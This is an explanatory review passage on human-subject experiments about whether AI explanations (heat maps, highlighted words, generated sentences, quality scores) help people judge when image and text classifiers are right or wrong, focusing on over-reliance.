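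A test of understanding can also reward people for trusting any explanation that looks sensible. In *Conversational Explanations* (2025), participants saw five photographs that three networks had labelled identically, and chose the network they thought would be most accurate on new photographs. Only the explanations differed. But the researchers had selected photographs for which the more accurate networks gave more reasonable explanations. Someone who picked the most plausible explanation each time would do well, but could still badly misjudge a network whose explanations are plausible and unfaithful.

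### Whether people accept right labels and reject wrong ones

For the intelligence analyst or a doctor, the most important outcome is whether an explanation helps them judge the network's answers. This is easy to misread, because an explanation can make users correct more often without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a network answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 70 right. Its users accept 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, so they are correct on 56 + 18 = 74 questions. An explanation then makes them 10 percentage points more likely to accept any answer. They are now correct on 63 + 15 = 78 questions, but they also accept 15 wrong answers instead of 12.

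In general, if the network's accuracy is $a$, and an explanation raises acceptance of right answers by $d_r$ and of wrong answers by $d_w$, the users' accuracy changes by

$$a\,d_r - (1-a)\,d_w.$$

When a network is usually right, an explanation that persuades people to accept everything will therefore improve their score.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, reviewed earlier studies in which explanations had helped people, and found that the AI alone would have done better than people with its help. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51.1% of the time on their own and 74.6% with the AI's help. The AI by itself was right 87.0% of the time, so the participants would have done better by always agreeing with it.

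To remove this effect, Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people online and kept about 100 for each condition. Some participants decided whether beer or book reviews were positive, with the most influential words highlighted as the explanation. Others answered questions from the American law school admission test, with a short written argument as the explanation.

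On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the network 84%. People who saw the network's label and confidence score were right 89% of the time. When the highlighted words were added, accuracy was 88%, which was not a significant change. Explanations brought no significant gain over the confidence score on the other two tasks either.

Although people's overall accuracy was stable, explanations tended to make them more accurate when the network was right. When it was wrong, people were less accurate on the beer reviews and the law questions with explanations than with the confidence score alone. The network labeled 42 of the 50 beer reviews correctly and 8 incorrectly. If an explanation persuades someone to accept one more correct label and one more incorrect one, their total stays the same, but they miss a larger share of the errors.

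The exception was the book reviews, where the explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the network was wrong. Most people could spot its mistakes on those reviews without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants may have learned to rely on the network less.

Kim and colleagues found that people also struggle to tell right labels from wrong ones on photographs. They showed participants one bird photograph at a time with an explanation of the network's label, and asked whether the label was right:

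| Explanation | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% |

ProtoPNet and ProtoTree compare parts of a photograph with stored examples. With every method, participants believed more than half of the wrong labels, which Kim and colleagues attribute to confirmation bias. But every group in the experiment saw explanations. The researchers had hidden the birds' names to stop people from using what they already knew, so a group without explanations would have had nothing to judge. The table therefore shows that people weren't very good at telling right labels from wrong ones, but it doesn't show that the explanations made them more trusting. Bansal and colleagues' experiment is better evidence for that.

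In a harder version, participants saw explanations for four labels side by side and tried to choose the correct label. With Grad-CAM, they chose correctly in 71.2% of cases when the network was right but only 26.4% when it was wrong, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that Kim and colleagues hid the activation values and sorted the stored examples by class, which isn't how such networks classify a photograph. The criticism is fair, so the figures for ProtoPNet and ProtoTree may be too pessimistic, but it doesn't affect those for the heat maps.

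### Sentences, heat maps or both

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) describes the most relevant experiment on written justifications. In it, 85 doctors and medical students, who were trained to read X-rays but were not specialist radiologists, judged an AI's suggestions about chest X-rays. Each participant saw 80 X-rays, of which 20 came with no explanation, 20 with a Grad-CAM heat map, 20 with an explanatory sentence and 20 with both. The researchers picked cases so that the AI was right 70% of the time. They presented the four conditions as different AI systems, but all four used the same image classifier.

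Sentences alone made people rely on the AI too much. Adding a heat map reduced this, and the combination was the most useful kind of explanation. This may be because a heat map lets the reader check the sentence. For example, if the sentence describes the base of the left lung but the map highlights the right shoulder, the reader can see that something is wrong. The heat map might also reduce overreliance just by slowing people down, and comparing the conditions can't separate these two effects.

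Three radiologists had rated each explanation's factual correctness, though not its faithfulness, on a scale from 1 to 7. One might expect better explanations to be more helpful, but this depended on whether the AI was right:

- In one case, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding into the lung's air sacs. Its explanations had high ratings, and they led participants to agree with the mistake.
- In another, it wrongly suggested a partly collapsed lung. The explanations were poor, and this helped participants to catch the error.

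An explanation therefore helps people judge a label if it gets visibly worse when the label is wrong. A system that wrote true and relevant-sounding sentences about every image would remove that warning. The system here had learned from radiologists' reports and, much like the bird generator described earlier, wrote each sentence after receiving the label, so it could easily have sounded like a radiologist defending a wrong diagnosis.

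### Why a convincing sentence can be worse than none

Suppose a network recognises bedrooms by their curtains and labels a photograph of a hotel lobby "bedroom". The lobby has curtains and a long sofa with cushions. A user who doubts the label would normally have to look at the room and judge for themselves. If the network adds the sentence "there is a bed and a pillow", the user looks for those objects instead, sees the sofa and cushions, and may well accept the label. This check is easier than judging the room, but the photograph will nearly always seem to pass it. A sentence about curtains would have sounded foolish, but it would have exposed the error.

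Bansal and colleagues' experiment with law questions comes close to testing this, though they designed it for another purpose. No program could write adequate arguments for the answers, so one of the researchers wrote them, shortening a textbook's explanations for correct answers and inventing arguments in the same style for incorrect ones. The researcher aimed to make both sound equally good. The network did not help write the arguments, so they could not contain information about how it had reached its answers.

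When the network was wrong, people who saw an argument for its answer did worse than people who saw only its confidence score. But participants liked written arguments. In one condition, they also saw an argument for the next most likely answer whenever the network was unsure. Of these participants, 63% said the AI's assistance had helped them, compared with 45% of those who saw only the confidence score, although the two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy.

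The experiment included no faithful arguments for comparison, so it can't show how much of the harm came from unfaithfulness. A persuasive argument for a wrong answer might mislead people even if it were faithful.

### What reduces over-reliance

A confidence score is the simplest remedy, and it has proved hard to improve on. On the beer reviews, the whole improvement from 82% to 89% came when people saw the score alongside the network's label, though the label must account for part of it. A user who checked only the 25 reviews on which the network was least confident would have found seven of its eight mistakes. Bansal and colleagues first had to recalibrate the scores on separate data, because the original ones didn't match how often the network was right.

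Explanations can also show evidence against the label. For a review that the network called positive, Bansal and colleagues also highlighted the most negative words. An adaptive version did this only when the network's confidence was below the median. As intended, people agreed with the network less often when it was unsure, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. Doubting the network's answer doesn't tell people which answer is right, and the adaptive version gives no counter-evidence for mistakes made with high confidence. Replacing the program's highlights with a person's made no significant difference either.

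This is still worth trying with systems such as Gallant's program and Wojciechowski and colleagues' pipeline, which leave out the evidence against a label but could print it with little extra work.

A newer remedy is to show people scores for the explanation's quality. *Believing without Seeing* (2025) studied models that answer questions about images and explain their answers in words. Participants judged whether the answers were right, with or without these scores. One score measured how faithful the explanation was to the image, and the other measured how well it distinguished the chosen answer from the alternatives. On one collection of questions, showing the product of the two scores raised participants' accuracy by 11.1% and reduced over-reliance by 15.4%, compared with showing the explanation alone. Random scores did not work as well, so the benefit didn't come just from seeing a number.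 Each score by itself reduced over-reliance by only 2 to 4%.

These are the most encouraging recent figures for written explanations. However, like the phrase-critic for bird descriptions, the scores probably can't detect evidence in the image that the model never used.

Showing people similar past cases may help them more than explaining the current one. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) summarises an earlier experiment in which people received an AI's advice with either highlighted evidence or examples of similar cases. Only the examples improved people's performance, both on tables of data and on text. On the tables, people given highlights did worse than people who received no advice. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* itself replaces the human participants with AI models that can read text and images, to test whether they rank the conditions in the same order. This would make testing much cheaper, but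 the models can't yet replace human readers. On the text task, they were so accurate without advice that explanations could improve their performance very little.

None of these experiments tests the full chain from hot-spot to sentence. Wojciechowski and colleagues' study comes closest, but it doesn't show whether their texts would help people catch wrong labels. The experiments also don't compare a fixed template with a language model's wording of the same evidence. A suitable test would show three groups the same photographs, labels and confidence scores. One group would see nothing more, another would also see the template's sentence, and the third would also see the language model's version. The researchers would then report separately how many right labels and how many wrong labels each group accepted.
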